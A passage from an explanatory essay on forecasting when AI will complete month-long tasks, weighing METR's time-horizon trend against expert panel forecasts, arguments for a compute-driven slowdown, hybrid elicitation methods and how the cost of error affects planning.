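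The rule assumes unbiased estimates, and the panel's estimates may be biased towards late dates. The Mythos result in May was already close to the panel's figure for December, so that figure was probably about half a year late. Making the panel's date six months earlier would shift the combined date by only three or four weeks, because the panel has so little weight.

Cotra's later guess of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 would put the milestone between about March and May 2027. Adding it as a third source would mostly be double counting, since she works at METR and started from its trend.

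#### Adding an argument for a break

An argument usually doesn't come with a date to average, so it's easier to treat it as changing the probability of a break in the trend. For example, a shortage of computing power that slowed progress to 42% of its old pace would lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to 312.

If this happened at the beginning of 2027, about 1.3 doublings would remain. Completing them would take until February 2028 instead of June 2027, a delay of nearly eight months.

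If the trend began in 2019, Lindy's law gives a one-in-eight chance of such a break within a year, or odds of 1 to 7. A reader who thinks the signs of shortage are twice as likely just before a break as in an ordinary year should double the odds to 2 to 7, or a 22% chance. Weighting the delay by 22% moves the average date by less than two months. The argument affects the late part of the range more than its centre.

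There is also evidence against a shortage so far. The Indian Express reports that METR found no sign of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic that would stop progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have recently been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. If horizons grew 1.9 times as fast as the 131-day rate from January 2027, the milestone would come at the end of March, less than three months early. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the report had several plausible interpretations, so this argument shouldn't get full weight either.

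The panelists expected a slowdown, perhaps because of the shortage, so adding the shortage argument in full to an estimate that already includes the panel could count it twice. Without a separate adjustment for the shortage, and with a correlation of 0.25, the combined date is about the end of October 2027, with an 80% range from August 2026 to January 2029.

### Methods that join data and judgement

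That calculation combined the panel's forecast with the trend only after the panelists had finished. Other methods combine different kinds of knowledge while people are still forecasting.

*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a hybrid form of elicitation in which technical experts and people who know about policy and technology adoption contribute in turn, so that the forecast reflects more than the technology itself. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who weren't. This was a change in the right direction because experts' ranges have often been too narrow, though wider ranges aren't automatically better.

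Another method uses expert judgement to assess a technology's design and data to estimate its rate of progress. Experts seem better at judging a design than at predicting its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues (2024) had experts rate how complex each component of a technology was and how much customising it needed. They then matched the ratings to the rates of cost reduction of similar technologies. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%.

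Something similar might work for AI. Experts could score how far a type of work depends on judgement or unwritten knowledge, and forecasters could use the rate measured for work with similar scores. Forecasters would first need such rates for many kinds of work, but most existing series cover software.

Sarma and colleagues advise comparing several imperfect signals instead of looking for one definitive measure. They rate robustness as high for computing trends and investment, medium for the continuation of scaling laws, and low for specific AGI dates. These ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. Since language models drafted most of their report, the ratings are best read as a summary of published views, checked by researchers.

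They also recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to plan for, much as defence planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely. Averaging the forecasts can hide these scenarios. If half of a panel expects a milestone in 2028 and the other half expects it in 2050, the average is 2039, which nobody on the panel expects. A plan that copes with both 2028 and 2050 would be more useful than one built around 2039.

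They suggest that one sign it's time to reconsider a slow scenario is AI completing several-week software projects on its own, which is close to METR's month-long tasks. But they warn against setting automatic responses in advance, because people disagree about what a milestone means even after AI reaches it.

### Distance, target and the cost of error

The shortage argument delayed the date for month-long tasks by under eight months because few doublings remained. For tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the 131-day rate gives September 2028. With the same slowdown from January 2027, the date would be February 2031, a delay of almost two and a half years. Arguments about breaks in the trend therefore deserve much more attention when forecasts extend further ahead.

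Small assumptions about the curve also matter more for distant dates. In the AI Futures Project's model, one number sets how quickly successive doublings become easier or harder. METR notes that changing this number can move the predicted arrival of the first "automated coder" from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for choosing it. Experts also do badly beyond about five years, so this isn't a reason to replace the trend with a panel for distant dates. Both errors grow with distance, so the forecaster has to widen the range.

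Changing the target can matter more than adding a panel. The 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours at work. Reaching 167 hours would take another 5.8 doublings. At 131 days each, that would happen around the end of 2028, almost a year and a half later than the date based on METR's tests. The doubling rate for everyday work is uncertain. OpenAI reports that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, but Naam finds much slower growth than the benchmark trend when he requires 80% success.

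The invented errors below show how the weights might change with the target if the correlation stays at 0.25:

| Target | Trend's typical error | Panel's typical error | Weight on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 1 year | 2 years | 88% |
| Usefulness at work | 2 years | 2 years | 50% |
| Effects on society | 4 years | 3 years | 32% |

The trend here is in test scores. In a forecast of AI's usefulness at work, a long series of workplace measurements would deserve more weight than either the test scores or the panel. For effects on society, laws and investment can matter as much as AI's abilities, so a trend in test scores leaves out much of what determines when those effects will happen.

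The consequences of being wrong shouldn't change these weights, because they don't affect when AI will reach a milestone, but they do affect which part of the range to plan for. Suppose each month of being unprepared is four times as bad as each month of preparing too early. The best plan is then to be ready by the date with a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance that the milestone has already arrived. With the October 2027 estimate, that date is about January 2027. If the ratio were reversed, the best date would be the one with an 80% chance, or about August 2028.

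Sarma and colleagues apply this reasoning to policy. They recommend that governments assume the shorter plausible timelines for dangerous capabilities, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building a testing programme too soon. Governments can wait to spend most of the money for displaced workers until the effects have been measured, as long as the programmes already exist. They add that people can use the threat of a catastrophe to justify almost any expense, while the harms of premature regulation, such as research that nobody attempts, are easy to miss.

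A company that has borrowed to build data centres, by contrast, could lose the most if useful AI arrives late. It should therefore take the shortage argument seriously, even though that argument moves the central date by less than two months.
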